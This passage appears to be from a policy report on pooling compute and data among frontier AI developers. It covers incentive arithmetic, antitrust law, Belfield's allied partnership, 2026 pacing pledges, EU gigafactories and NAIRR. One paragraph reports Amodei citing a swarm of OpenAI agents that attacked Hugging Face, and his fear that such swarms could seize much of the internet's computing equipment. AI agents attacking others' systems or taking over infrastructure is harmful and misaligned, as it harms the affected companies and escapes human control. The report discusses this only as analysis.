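Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the leading developer expects to win 60 of it on its own. A pool offers it 40. The leader also thinks that its joining would make a disaster less likely, and it values that reduction at 5. Joining is therefore worth 45 to it and staying out is worth 60, so it stays out. Any one of these changes would bring it in:

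- The other members raise its share above 55 and divide less than 45 among themselves.
- The pool saves it more than 15 in costs, for example by paying for chips.
- A government restricts training outside the pool, so that the leader expects less than 45 if it goes alone.
- The leader comes to value the lower risk at more than 20.

The value of lower risk to a leading developer depends on how bad it thinks a disaster would be. If it counts a disaster as a loss of 100, joining must cut the chance of disaster by more than 20 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it counts the loss as 1,000, a cut of just over 2 points is enough. Persuading a leader that the danger is real may therefore be cheaper than buying it out. But only the reduction that comes from its own joining counts, and a developer that expects the others to slow down anyway can benefit from the extra safety without joining.

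Overconfidence makes the bargain harder to reach. If there is 100 to divide and three developers each expect to win 50 by competing alone, no division will satisfy them all unless the savings and lower risk from pooling are worth another 50. Rendall and colleagues warn that two states might go to war because each believed it had a good chance of winning. That optimism would also keep them from joining a pool.

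States may also count a rival's gain as their own loss. If the leader in the example subtracts half of its rival's gain, going alone is worth 60 − 20 = 40 and pooling is worth 40 − 30 = 10. Leaving risk aside, the advantage of going alone grows from 20 to 30. Abecassis and colleagues estimate that the United States controls about 75 percent of the world's AI compute and China 15 percent. In its scenarios for 2028, Anthropic urges democracies not to squander their lead in compute or make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A government that took this advice would count Chinese access to shared chips as a loss in itself.

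### Inducements and compulsion

Cheaper compute is the obvious inducement, and it should become more attractive as costs rise. Abecassis and colleagues project, very roughly, that the most expensive training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025. A training run costs the same however many people later use the model, so members can split the cost and all use the result. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that only a few technology giants and their partner developers can still afford frontier training. A developer that rents its chips from a rival might welcome a public supplier. The giants already have chips, and their investors will pay for more. Cheap compute therefore appeals most to developers who are behind, and they will use it to catch up unless the pool limits what they do with it.

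A guaranteed share of the benefits is worth more to a leader, if it believes the guarantee. Belfield's model is the Joint Strike Fighter, the American programme that built the F-35 with allied money. Its three tiers of partners differ in how much they pay, how much technology they receive and how early they get the aircraft. These partners still need one another once the aircraft are in service, but a country that controlled AGI might no longer need its partners' money or chips, so the guarantee would be least reliable when the benefits were largest. Companies would also want something for their shareholders. Belfield notes that AI companies pay their staff largely in shares and that technology makes up about a third of the value of the S&P 500 index of large American companies. An American government would therefore not want a pool that stopped those companies from profiting.

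A pool could attract developers by capping the damages owed by members that follow its safety rules. Congress did something similar for nuclear power in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from liability. The Price-Anderson Act limited what reactor operators would have to pay after an accident. A cap is tempting for a government because it costs nothing until something goes wrong. But a developer that doesn't pay for the harm it causes has less reason to prevent it, so the cap should lapse when a member breaks the rules. A cap also gives little incentive to a developer that doesn't expect to lose in court.

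Governments could instead buy AI only from members. That would put pressure on a developer that depends on public contracts, but one that sells mainly to businesses and consumers might accept the loss. Governments would also hurt themselves if the leading developer still refused to join, because their own agencies and armed forces would have to use inferior models.

Compulsion can work where inducements are too small, because it makes staying outside the pool less rewarding for a developer. In a passage quoted in The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel*, Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says he thinks regulating all American frontier companies is the most effective way to slow development because it covers unwilling companies too. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that the government should be able to block the deployment of models that pose a significant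 risk of catastrophe. The American government already has some of this power. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models went offline for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers.

Blocking a release doesn't stop a developer from training the model or using it for its own research. Controlling chips would. Belfield suggests that governments let companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they submit to oversight, and governments could likewise make membership in a pool the condition. But a government can compel only the developers within its reach. If the United States restricts its own companies, it reduces what they can gain by competing alone but increases what Chinese developers can expect to gain, and a government that believes it is in a race will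 be slow to impose such restrictions.

### The competition-law obstacle

Developers that cooperate voluntarily must also comply with competition law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements as automatically illegal, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

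The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which Congress passed in 1984 and extended to joint production in 1993, reduces the antitrust risk of joint research. Courts must judge a joint research venture by the rule of reason, and if its members notify the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages rather than triple damages. The Act doesn't make a venture lawful, and it doesn't cover most agreements that restrict the members' other research. A shared computing cluster could therefore qualify, but a clause obliging members to slow down in their own data centres probably couldn't. SEMATECH, the chip makers' consortium, avoided this problem because its members could do as much of their own research as they liked.

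The EU's rules make a similar distinction. Article 101 of the TFEU forbids agreements that restrict competition unless they bring benefits and meet certain conditions, such as giving consumers a fair share of those benefits. A 2023 regulation automatically exempts many research agreements, but it covers competitors only if their combined market share is at most 25 percent. The leading AI developers would probably exceed that limit together and have to show that their agreement meets the conditions in Article 101.

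An agreement to slow down is harder to defend than one to share equipment because it resembles a cartel. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted that carmakers may develop technology together, but objected to their agreeing to hold it back. Unlike holding back cleaner exhaust technology, holding back an AI model might make the world safer, but American courts have been unreceptive to safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, since Congress had already decided in favour of it.

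Uncertainty about antitrust law may also deter less ambitious cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, includes resource pooling among the kinds of coordination that antitrust risk might discourage even when they are clearly beneficial, and looks for ways to allow them while keeping the core principles of competition law. Lawfare treats a coordinated pause as the most acute case of this problem, and quotes a leading company saying it would expect to slow or pause if others near the frontier verifiably did the same.

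*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Amodei has asked for a waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on pace. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. The American Conservative expects a cartel that would protect Anthropic from newcomers, and objects that the evaluators Amodei favours have ties to his company. Amodei had responded to a similar charge in August, telling Fortune (2026) that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller ones, often by exempting firms with low revenue or small training budgets.

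An exemption for small firms only protects a newcomer until it gets close to the frontier, when it faces the same limits as the companies it wants to overtake. But the critics' remedy would prevent developers from making the one agreement that could slow them all. The least risky solution is for a government to set the limit itself, because companies that obey a law haven't conspired. If it prefers to grant an antitrust exemption, it could restrict the exemption to agreements on the pace of research, exclude prices and customers, attend the meetings and set an expiry date. An American exemption still wouldn't bind the European Commission.

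### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes bringing participants in gradually. His public–private partnership would include the United States, allies such as the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some EU states, and companies ranging from AI developers to chip makers. He prefers the F-35 fighter programme to CERN as a model because frontier AI has much greater military value than particle physics, though he admits that the fighter programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

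The governments would first agree on money, location and partners, and order next-generation chips, because the current generation would already be sold. The partnership would then run a pilot, building a cluster and training a frontier model on it with strict testing throughout. Members would use the model through the partnership's servers or through licensed organisations with their own copies. If the pilot went well, the partnership would scale up with each new generation of chips, every one or two years, and members could decide each time whether to pay for another round.

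The partnership would then bring in the remaining private and national projects. Belfield wouldn't ban private frontier training, but chip makers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps exclusively, for a set period. Other buyers would get them once the partnership had moved on to the next generation. The last stage would be agreements with adversaries. China couldn't join, because Belfield considers the risk of theft unacceptable, but the partnership could show it evidence about training runs and might even admit inspectors.

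Introducing the partnership in stages helps with participation. Joining the pilot requires little of anyone, and once the partnership gets the best chips first, a company outside it can no longer expect 60. However, a leading company that foresees losing its chip supply has a reason to oppose the pilot, or to sign long contracts with chip makers before it begins. Belfield replies that companies should be able to profit from the partnership. He thinks the alternative, nationalisation, is very unlikely, because it would mean either paying the owners trillions of dollars or expropriating them.

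Belfield considers whether the allies could use their control over chip making to build a rival project if the United States excluded them. He doubts it, because the East Asian allies depend on American protection from China. He expects the US government to make the decisions and the allies to be content with consultation and the right to leave.

He ranks this partnership against a private project and a purely national one on seven properties, several of which give the same order:

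| What the project should be | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate; safe | Allied | National | Private |
| Free of harmful racing; peaceful; hard to misuse | Allied | Private | National |
| Secure against theft | National | Allied | Private |
| Feasible | Private | National | Allied |

The allied project ranks first on five of the seven properties, but ranks show only the order, and those first places matter little if the project has only a tiny chance of happening. Belfield presents the ranking as a contribution to a debate, and parts of it are open to challenge. He argues that China would fear a surprise attack less from an allied project, because the United States couldn't secretly persuade so many partners to take part. Yet he also expects the clusters to be on American soil, guarded by American security services, and allies with so little control might not learn of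 a plan in time.

The partnership's top rank for avoiding a race is doubtful for a similar reason. Reserving the best chips for the partnership would extend restrictions that China already resents, and Belfield concedes that adversaries could feel threatened. Like Aschenbrenner, he relies on a clear lead to leave time for caution, but China could shorten that lead with a larger effort of its own. He rejects a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, and his ranking covers only Western projects, so it doesn't compare his partnership with the joint US–China laboratory.

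### What the leaders offered in 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government. The blogger thezvi reprints it in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and they ask the US to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They don't ask anyone to slow down yet, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* also stresses, and they don't mention sharing compute or data.

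An early count of the letter's signatures found 546 from Anthropic, 350 from OpenAI and 199 from Google, about 4 percent of their combined staff, though the signatories included Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter, but OpenAI placed the need for pacing "at some point in the future". The signatures are good evidence that many insiders are worried, but signing required no sacrifice from the companies. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the result as a consensus that no developer can safely act on alone.

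In early September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the developers to set up a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the federal government to act (New York State Assembly, 2026).

On 12 September, Amodei went further than the letter, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers must slow the growth of their models' capabilities. He says he changed his mind because AI has been speeding up its own development since about the summer, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet's computing equipment. In terms of the example, he now values lower risk more. But he hasn't offered to accept a smaller share, since he says that coordinated pacing would work "without sacrificing commercial advantage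 or the United States' lead in AI".

His plan has three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic has committed only to the first step. None of the steps, as he summarises them, requires anyone to pool compute or data.

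The replies committed the other companies to even less. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, agreed about pacing and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* fairly describes this as less than a full endorsement of the plan. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk later added that research was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding releases might reduce misuse, but a race to automate AI research would continue inside the companies.

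Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial racing is dangerous but doubts that the industry should police itself. He observes that Anthropic is currently winning, is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told investors about a $30 trillion market. Such a company would benefit from a limit that froze everyone's position, but not from a pool that divided the winnings. If Anthropic joined a pool, it would have to explain why to its new shareholders.

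Governments have offered no more than the companies. The White House accord of September is voluntary. In the same month, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Reuters. The reported terms of these agreements don't include shared chips or data. Dean Ball of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, thinks coordination on pace could start with the United States and China alone. Of the companies' promises, outside evaluators are probably the most useful for a pool, because a developer that has already let outsiders watch its training runs has less to hide from the other members.

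## Building and sharing out public compute

Developers have little reason to join a public pool, or accept its conditions, unless it offers compute they can't easily get elsewhere. The largest companies can already get a great deal. *Microsoft, Meta And Google Just Silenced AI Spending Critics* (Malik, 2026) put the 2026 spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta for data centres, chips and other equipment at about $725 billion after their first-quarter results. By the end of October the range was $720–740 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), with Amazon accounting for $220 billion, Google for about $200 billion, Microsoft for $170 billion and Meta for about $140 billion.

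The European Union hopes to raise more than €30 billion (about $34 billion, by the German broadcaster DW's conversion) from public and private sources for its AI gigafactories. The four companies spend that much in 17 days, whereas the European money will arrive over several years. The Centre for Future Generations proposes a European laboratory that would cost €30–35 billion over three years, about 5 percent of what the four companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

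These comparisons make public plans look less feasible than they are, because the companies' totals include Amazon's warehouses and the chips that run finished models for millions of customers. A single training run costs much less. Abecassis and colleagues project that the most expensive one of 2028 would cost $6.6 billion. A public pool with €30 billion could therefore afford a frontier run if it spent most of the money on one site and one purpose, but not if it divided the money among seven sites and thousands of users.

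Private spending could also fall. Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026) reports that the four companies lost $900 billion in market value in one day after their third-quarter results, and that only Microsoft had positive cash flow after its investments. If investors forced the companies to cut back, public chips would become a larger share of the total and more attractive to developers. There is little sign of cutbacks yet. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which draws on the Financial Times, reports that SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI, plans to raise its investment from $88 billion this year to $278 billion in 2027.

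### One frontier run or thousands of projects

Suppose a developer wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 operations, about the size of the largest publicly estimated runs of 2025, on a site with 100,000 chips. Each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, which is roughly what an Nvidia H100 does in practice, at about 40 percent of its theoretical speed. The site therefore performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, and the run takes 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days. Nobody else can use the site during that time.

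The same run would take much longer on most public machines. The table assumes H100-class chips at the same useful speed, except in the last row.

| Site | Chips available for the run | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Isambard-AI, the largest British public AI machine | 5,448 | 2,656 |
| Europe's most powerful AI factory today | 25,000 | 579 |
| Large gigafactory, first phase | 40,000 | 362 |
| Medium gigafactory, full size | 75,000 | 193 |
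| Large gigafactory, full size | 100,000 | 145 |
| Large gigafactory, half its chips reserved for running models | 50,000 | 289 |
| Site with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer GB200 chips | 100,000 | 58 |

A GB200 chip does about two and a half times as much useful work as an H100, which shortens the run to 58 days. However, the gigafactory tender sets its first-phase minimums in H100 equivalents, so a bidder that buys newer chips can buy fewer of them. A large site could meet the minimum of 40,000 H100 equivalents with 16,000 GB200s, and the run would still take a year.

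Frontier training runs are also growing. If the most expensive run of 2028 costs 13 times as much as that of 2025, as Abecassis and colleagues project, it will involve at least 13 times as many operations, because each operation keeps getting cheaper. Such a run would occupy 100,000 GB200s for about two years. The gigafactories will probably not reach full size before 2029, so if planners size them for today's frontier runs, they will be too small for the frontier runs of that time.

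The same 145 days, or 347 million chip-hours, could serve many smaller users instead of one frontier run. Europe's AI factories treat a request for more than 50,000 chip-hours as large-scale. The site could grant almost 7,000 requests for 50,000 chip-hours, each enough to adapt an existing model or train a small one.

Neither choice does much to slow a race. Thousands of small projects don't affect competition at the frontier. A single frontier run adds a competitor or subsidises an existing one, unless it replaces a run the user would have made on private chips. A third choice is to reserve part of the site for safety research. A tenth of the site for 145 days provides 5 × 10^25 operations, more than twice what GPT-4 took to train, by the figures in *The NAIRR Pilot*, from CSET, a security and technology research centre at Georgetown University. That wouldn't produce a frontier model, but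 it would let researchers train models large enough to behave in interesting ways and study how they work.

### Europe's factories and gigafactories

EuroHPC, the body through which the EU and its partner countries buy supercomputers together, already oversees 19 AI factories. These centres combine a supercomputer with advice and training for companies. The biggest has 25,000 high-performance processors, according to Agence Europe. EuroHPC's fastest machine, JUPITER in Germany, ranks fifth in the world (EuroHPC JU, *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings*, 2026). A second machine of its class should arrive in France in 2027.

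Start-ups and small companies can use the factories free of charge. A newcomer can request up to 5,000 chip-hours to try things out, and a more experienced company can request up to 50,000 through a fast procedure. Larger requests take longer to assess. These rules suit a company that wants to adapt a model to its own business. A site with 100,000 chips would use 50,000 chip-hours in only half an hour.

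In July 2026 EuroHPC invited consortia of companies, public bodies and investors to build up to seven gigafactories, more than the four the Commission first described. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) gives their eventual minimum sizes as 75,000 chips at each of four medium sites and 100,000 at each of three large ones, for a total of at least 600,000. If those chips are roughly H100-class, that would be more than half of what Abecassis and colleagues thought the United States had in October 2025, though the United States will have far more by the time Europe finishes.

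EuroHPC and 18 member states will buy computing time from the consortia rather than own the gigafactories. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) describes this public money as an "anchor customer" that makes the investment less risky for private partners. Public and private users in the participating countries will have access, particularly start-ups and smaller companies. The services are to include training frontier models.

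Buying computing time from a consortium is quicker than building a public data centre, and it leaves maintenance to the consortium. But it limits what a government can require. A public owner could require certain tests of every user who trains a model, whereas a customer can directly set conditions only for the hours it has bought. Anything more would have to be in the contract. The summary in EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) sets requirements for the number of chips, the power supply, and the efficient use of energy and water. It lists competitiveness among the programme's aims but includes no requirement about the pace of development or model testing.

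Most of the public money isn't certain yet. According to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*, each medium site can get up to €100 million from the EU in its first phase and €400 million more in its second, and a large site can get twice as much. If all seven sites go ahead, that comes to €1 billion for the first phase and €4 billion for the second, and national governments are supposed to match both. Open Future points out that only about €1 billion of the EU money is firm, which is just enough for the first phase. The rest depends on the EU budget from 2028, which governments have yet to agree on.

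The tender has gone slowly. Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) reported on 22 October, citing unnamed sources, that nobody had yet bid and that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. In early November EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could complete their budget procedures. At the end of November it extended the deadline for the large sites to 30 December, according to the Spanish legal news site El Derecho.

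The lack of bids in October is weak evidence that companies aren't interested, because they rarely submit a complicated tender three weeks early. Several groups are preparing bids. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* lists consortia around Telefónica in Spain, Orange and Iliad in France, and Telia and Nokia in the Nordic and Baltic countries, but adds that Deutsche Telekom is wary of the economics. Telia's group plans to spread its site over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. This would make the site less vulnerable to a power cut and could serve thousands of small users well, but it would make a single large training run harder, because the chips have to exchange data constantly during the run.

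The more serious doubts concern demand. Fakti.bg's *Construction of artificial intelligence factories at a standstill* relays a report in which participants in the tender say that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They also object to a requirement to divide capacity equally between training and running models, because they estimate that current demand is about 30 percent training and 70 percent running. The public contribution covers about a third of the cost of the AI chips, but none of the cost of buildings, networks, staff or electricity. The account is second-hand, and the bidders have an interest in getting better terms. Still, if the bidders are right about demand, the gigafactories will mostly run models that other companies have trained, and will have little effect on the race to train better ones.

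### Programmes in the United States and Britain

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) grew out of the national research cloud that Stanford campaigned for. It began as a pilot in January 2024, mostly with time on supercomputers that federal agencies had already paid for. CSET estimated that these had a combined capacity of about 5,000 H100s. Because the machines were also used for other work, the pilot could allocate only about 3.2 × 10^24 operations to AI projects. That is 0.6 percent of the frontier run in the example, and a full-size large gigafactory could perform that many operations in 22 hours. The estimate overstates what those machines could do, because CSET assumed that they ran at their theoretical top speed, but it dates from 2024 and leaves out machines that joined later.

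One old supercomputer, Summit, provided 87.5 percent of the capacity, and its operators planned to switch it off in October 2024. A compute pool needs a budget for replacing its machines, which is harder to get from a legislature than money for the launch.

Researchers in the United States can apply to NAIRR at no cost. A full request requires a three-page proposal, which other scientists review. According to *Requesting Resources via the NAIRR Pilot* (2025), applicants can also ask for a small, capped amount and hear back within two weeks, or work closely with one of the companies that contribute to the programme. UCR Research Computing's *Using NAIRR Pilot for AI Research* (2026) recommends NAIRR to staff at the University of California, Riverside, for training jobs that need hundreds of H100 chips or the older A100s. That is more than most university groups can usually get, but a frontier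 developer uses more than a hundred times as many.

Demand for NAIRR's compute exceeds supply. Slides from the NAIRR Pilot from about March 2025 list more than 600 requests and 350 approved projects. The refusal rate was probably below the roughly 40 percent these figures suggest, because some requests may still have been under review. European bidders worry about too little demand while American administrators worry about too much, most likely because NAIRR's hours are free and somebody has to pay for a gigafactory's. A long queue for free compute therefore doesn't show planners how many users would pay for it.

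NAIRR is growing modestly. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads the programme, announced a permanent operations centre in San Diego. By then the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects and had over 25 private partners, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that the centre will receive $35 million over five years. Another NSF programme offers $100 million, about what the four big companies spend in an hour, for up to ten regional hubs. This money will pay mainly for coordination and training, while universities, states, companies and charities pool the machines. NAIRR also has no permanent legal status, and senators had to reintroduce the bill to establish it permanently, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*.

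In FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*, Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, doesn't expect the agency to keep up with the companies and accepts that it will be "priced out" of the very highest end of computing. She wants many researchers to have access to the next level down, close enough to the top that a promising idea can move up. That is a sensible aim for science policy, and it would also give the leading developers more ideas to use.

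Britain's AI Research Resource consists mainly of two machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and the smaller Dawn in Cambridge. UK Research and Innovation, the government's research funder, invites academics and small companies to apply for time on them. In January 2025 the government promised to expand the resource at least twentyfold by 2030, which would make it about as big as one large gigafactory. It had already promised its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, priority access to public supercomputers. The institute tests the leading companies' models, so this is one of the few cases where public compute supports work directly relevant to how those companies behave.

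California has a plan for a public computing cluster, CalCompute, but has not built it. SB 53, a state law of September 2025, provides for a consortium to design the cluster, which would preferably belong to the University of California. The consortium's report to the legislature is due by 1 January 2027, and this part of the law takes effect only if the legislature funds it.

### Whether large developers have noticed

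Public compute has clearly widened access. According to Bruch, NAIRR has connected about 900 research teams and educators across all 50 American states with AI resources since 2024. Many of them could not have done the same work on their own universities' machines.

There is no good evidence that any of these programmes has changed how a large developer behaves. No leading company has said that it delayed a model, lengthened a test or cancelled a chip order because researchers could use a public machine. According to Fitzgerald's figures, the four companies' spending plans for 2026 rose from at least $640 billion in January to at least $720 billion in October, while NAIRR and the AI factories were operating. This is hardly a fair test, because the programmes were far too small to affect such plans and were not designed to. The gigafactories might be large enough for a better test, but nobody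 has started building one.

One small piece of evidence suggests that public compute may increase competition. When the French developer Mistral released its first model in 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a EuroHPC supercomputer in Italy, for their help. Mistral also rented private chips and raised a great deal of private money, so it would probably have existed anyway. But it became Europe's best-known competitor to the American companies, and the EU wants its shared facilities to help produce such competitors. In the spending contest described earlier, adding a developer raised total spending slightly.

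Public compute might still affect the race indirectly. If researchers could do ambitious work at a university, fewer of them would need to join a company, and independent scientists could check companies' claims about their models. CSET reports that the NAIRR pilot emphasized research on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, such research could help companies hold back if they use the results. Nobody seems to have traced a finding from one of these projects to a decision at a frontier developer. Such a study would be useful and inexpensive, since the list of supported projects is available and somebody could ask the companies.

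### The objection that public compute enriches the incumbents

Before NAIRR existed, two American research institutes, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, argued in *Democratize AI?* (2021) that it would strengthen the companies it was supposed to counterbalance. They expected the government to rent most of the computing power from the big cloud companies, so public money would go to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and a generation of researchers would learn to depend on their systems. They argued that giving more people access to the companies' infrastructure would not amount to sharing control over it.

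Daniel Ho, Jennifer King and colleagues at Stanford wrote a blueprint for the programme, *Building a National AI Research Resource* (2021). They recommended starting with commercial clouds, which the government could make available to researchers quickly, while testing publicly owned machines. They expected owning machines to be considerably cheaper than renting them in the long run if researchers kept them busy. On this view, the government would rent only temporarily and would build its own machines to reduce its dependence on commercial providers.

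NAIRR's history partly supports each side. The pilot began mainly with government machines, so the wholesale renting that AI Now feared didn't happen. But *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among the partners, and the Riverside guide says researchers can get credits for using OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The sums are trivial to companies of that size. Researchers' habits are a better reason for concern. A doctoral student who builds five years of work on one company's model will probably keep using it, and may hesitate to publish something that would annoy the company.

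Public ownership also does not reduce dependence on chip makers. *AI Chips and Systems for EU Compute Infrastructure* (Ceccarelli, 2026), a presentation by a European Commission official, puts Europe's dependence on foreign AI chips and systems at roughly 100 percent and warns of export controls, interrupted supplies and suppliers that can set their own prices. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. If public money pays only for AI chips, as participants in the tender say, nearly all of it will go to American suppliers, whoever owns the buildings. European AI Forum's *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), a letter on behalf of more than 3,000 European companies, supports the programme but asks EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty when it chooses the winners, to avoid replacing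 one dependence with another.

How much the objection matters depends on what a pool is for. A pool that ties its users to the incumbents fails if the government wants to spread power over AI more widely. It is less clearly a failure if the government wants to slow a race, because in most of the formal models fewer contestants mean less danger. A programme that produced several new frontier developers would resolve AI Now's criticism but make the race worse.

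### Conditions on access

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has studied public compute programmes in several countries. Its *Computing Commons* (2025) argues that more hardware alone doesn't reduce the largest companies' control over AI, and that governments should decide which public purpose the compute should serve and set conditions on its use. It adds that users need data, software and skilled support as well as chips. The institute focuses mainly on public benefit and market power, but such conditions could also be used to discourage racing between developers. For example, a public pool could require any developer that trains a model above a certain size on its chips to complete a fixed set of safety tests before release, and to report how much compute it uses for capability research elsewhere.

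Such conditions would bind only developers that need the chips, which excludes Google and probably every other current leader. They may still be useful. In the precipice model, when everyone's capabilities are known, the leader cuts back on safety because a runner-up might undercut it. If the runner-up had to pass the pool's tests, it couldn't undercut the leader by skipping them, and the leader could be more careful. Players who were behind in the experiment chose unsafe development more often, which also suggests that the weaker developers are the right ones to bind.

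For this to work, the runner-up must be close to the frontier and have no other source of chips on similar terms. Few developers fit that description now. A start-up that adapts a model for Portuguese tax offices isn't near the frontier, and OpenAI can rent from several suppliers. The conditions must also cost the developer less than the discount saves it. Suppose a pool charges $600 million for compute that costs $1 billion on the market, and the required tests delay the model by two months. A developer that expects to lose $150 million for each month of delay gains $100 million by accepting. If the race becomes so close that each month of delay would lose it $300 million, it loses $200 million by accepting and will rent elsewhere. A discount that is large enough when competition is weak may therefore be too small in a close race, which is the situation the conditions were written for. A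 pool that relies on a discount should set it with a close race in mind.

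## Pooling data

Economists call a dataset non-rival because any number of developers can use it at once. Sharing a dataset can therefore remove a developer's exclusive advantage without making developers queue for access, as they do for chips.

A pool can withdraw chips from a member that breaks the rules, but it can't take back data the member has already copied. In December 2023 the German non-profit LAION took down its list of more than five billion captioned images after Stanford researchers found links to child sexual abuse material in it, but people who had already downloaded the list could keep their copies. Once a developer has copied all the data it wants, it also has little reason to keep following the pool's conditions unless the pool keeps adding valuable data. A pool can avoid both problems by never letting the data leave its own computers.

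### What a shared licence saves

Suppose two developers each pay $200 million for the same licences to news archives and textbooks. If a pool instead buys the licences once for $200 million and splits the bill between them, each saves $100 million. If they spend the savings on chips, they have the same data as before and more compute, so pooling has shifted their competition from data to chips without reducing it.

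Developers that save money on data might not spend the savings on chips. A developer that can easily raise money has probably already bought all the chips it thinks are worth the price, so it might pass the savings on to its shareholders. A start-up that is short of cash is more likely to spend them on a bigger training run. Cheaper data would then mostly speed up the developers that are behind, which makes a race more dangerous in the precipice model.

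The saving may also be smaller than it looks. The owners of the archives would receive $200 million instead of $400 million, so they will probably ask the pool for more. Savings on work that developers would otherwise duplicate, such as labelling the same medical scans, are more secure because the pool needs less labour.

A lower price can also attract new competitors. A third developer that expects to gain $150 million from competing, before paying for data, won't spend $200 million on licences, but it would pay a third of the pool's bill, about $67 million.

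Pooling data reduces rivalry if developers have been competing for the data. Suppose two evenly matched developers are competing for a prize worth $1 billion, and the owner of an archive will sell it to only one of them. The buyer's chance of winning rises from 50 to 60 percent, and the other's falls to 40. Each developer's chance is 20 percentage points higher if it buys the archive than if its rival does, so each would bid up to $200 million. If a pool gives the archive to both, neither has a reason to bid for it, but they still compete for the prize.

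To weaken that larger contest, the pool could require members, as a condition of access, to spend their savings on safety tests or to limit the compute they use for capability research. It could also share the data that helps a leading developer stay ahead. The developer with the most popular model collects the most conversations and corrections from users, which help it train its next model. If it had to share these records, winning would be worth less. In the earlier spending contest with five developers, cutting the prize from 100 to 75 lowers total spending from 80 to 60. Companies would resist such a rule, and their users might too, because the records contain private conversations.

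### Building a data pool

The designer of a data pool first has to choose data that its users lack. Large developers already have most of the public web, so another copy would do little for them. A pool meant to improve safety could collect reports of accidents, failed tests and examples of models misbehaving. Each company has some of these, and sharing them would help the others avoid the same mistakes. Much scientific data would need work before it could be pooled. NSF says many existing datasets are not accessible, compatible with others or ready for automated AI systems.

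The pool then needs the right to share the data it has chosen. A 2019 EU directive lets research organisations copy works they have lawful access to and analyse them for scientific research. Companies can do something similar, but only if the owners haven't reserved their rights. A public institute might therefore be able to build a collection for its own scientists that it couldn't share with a commercial developer. American courts are still deciding when training on copyrighted work counts as fair use, and mistakes can be expensive. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. A pool's licences should therefore specify whether members may train commercial models and whether they may keep their copies after they leave.

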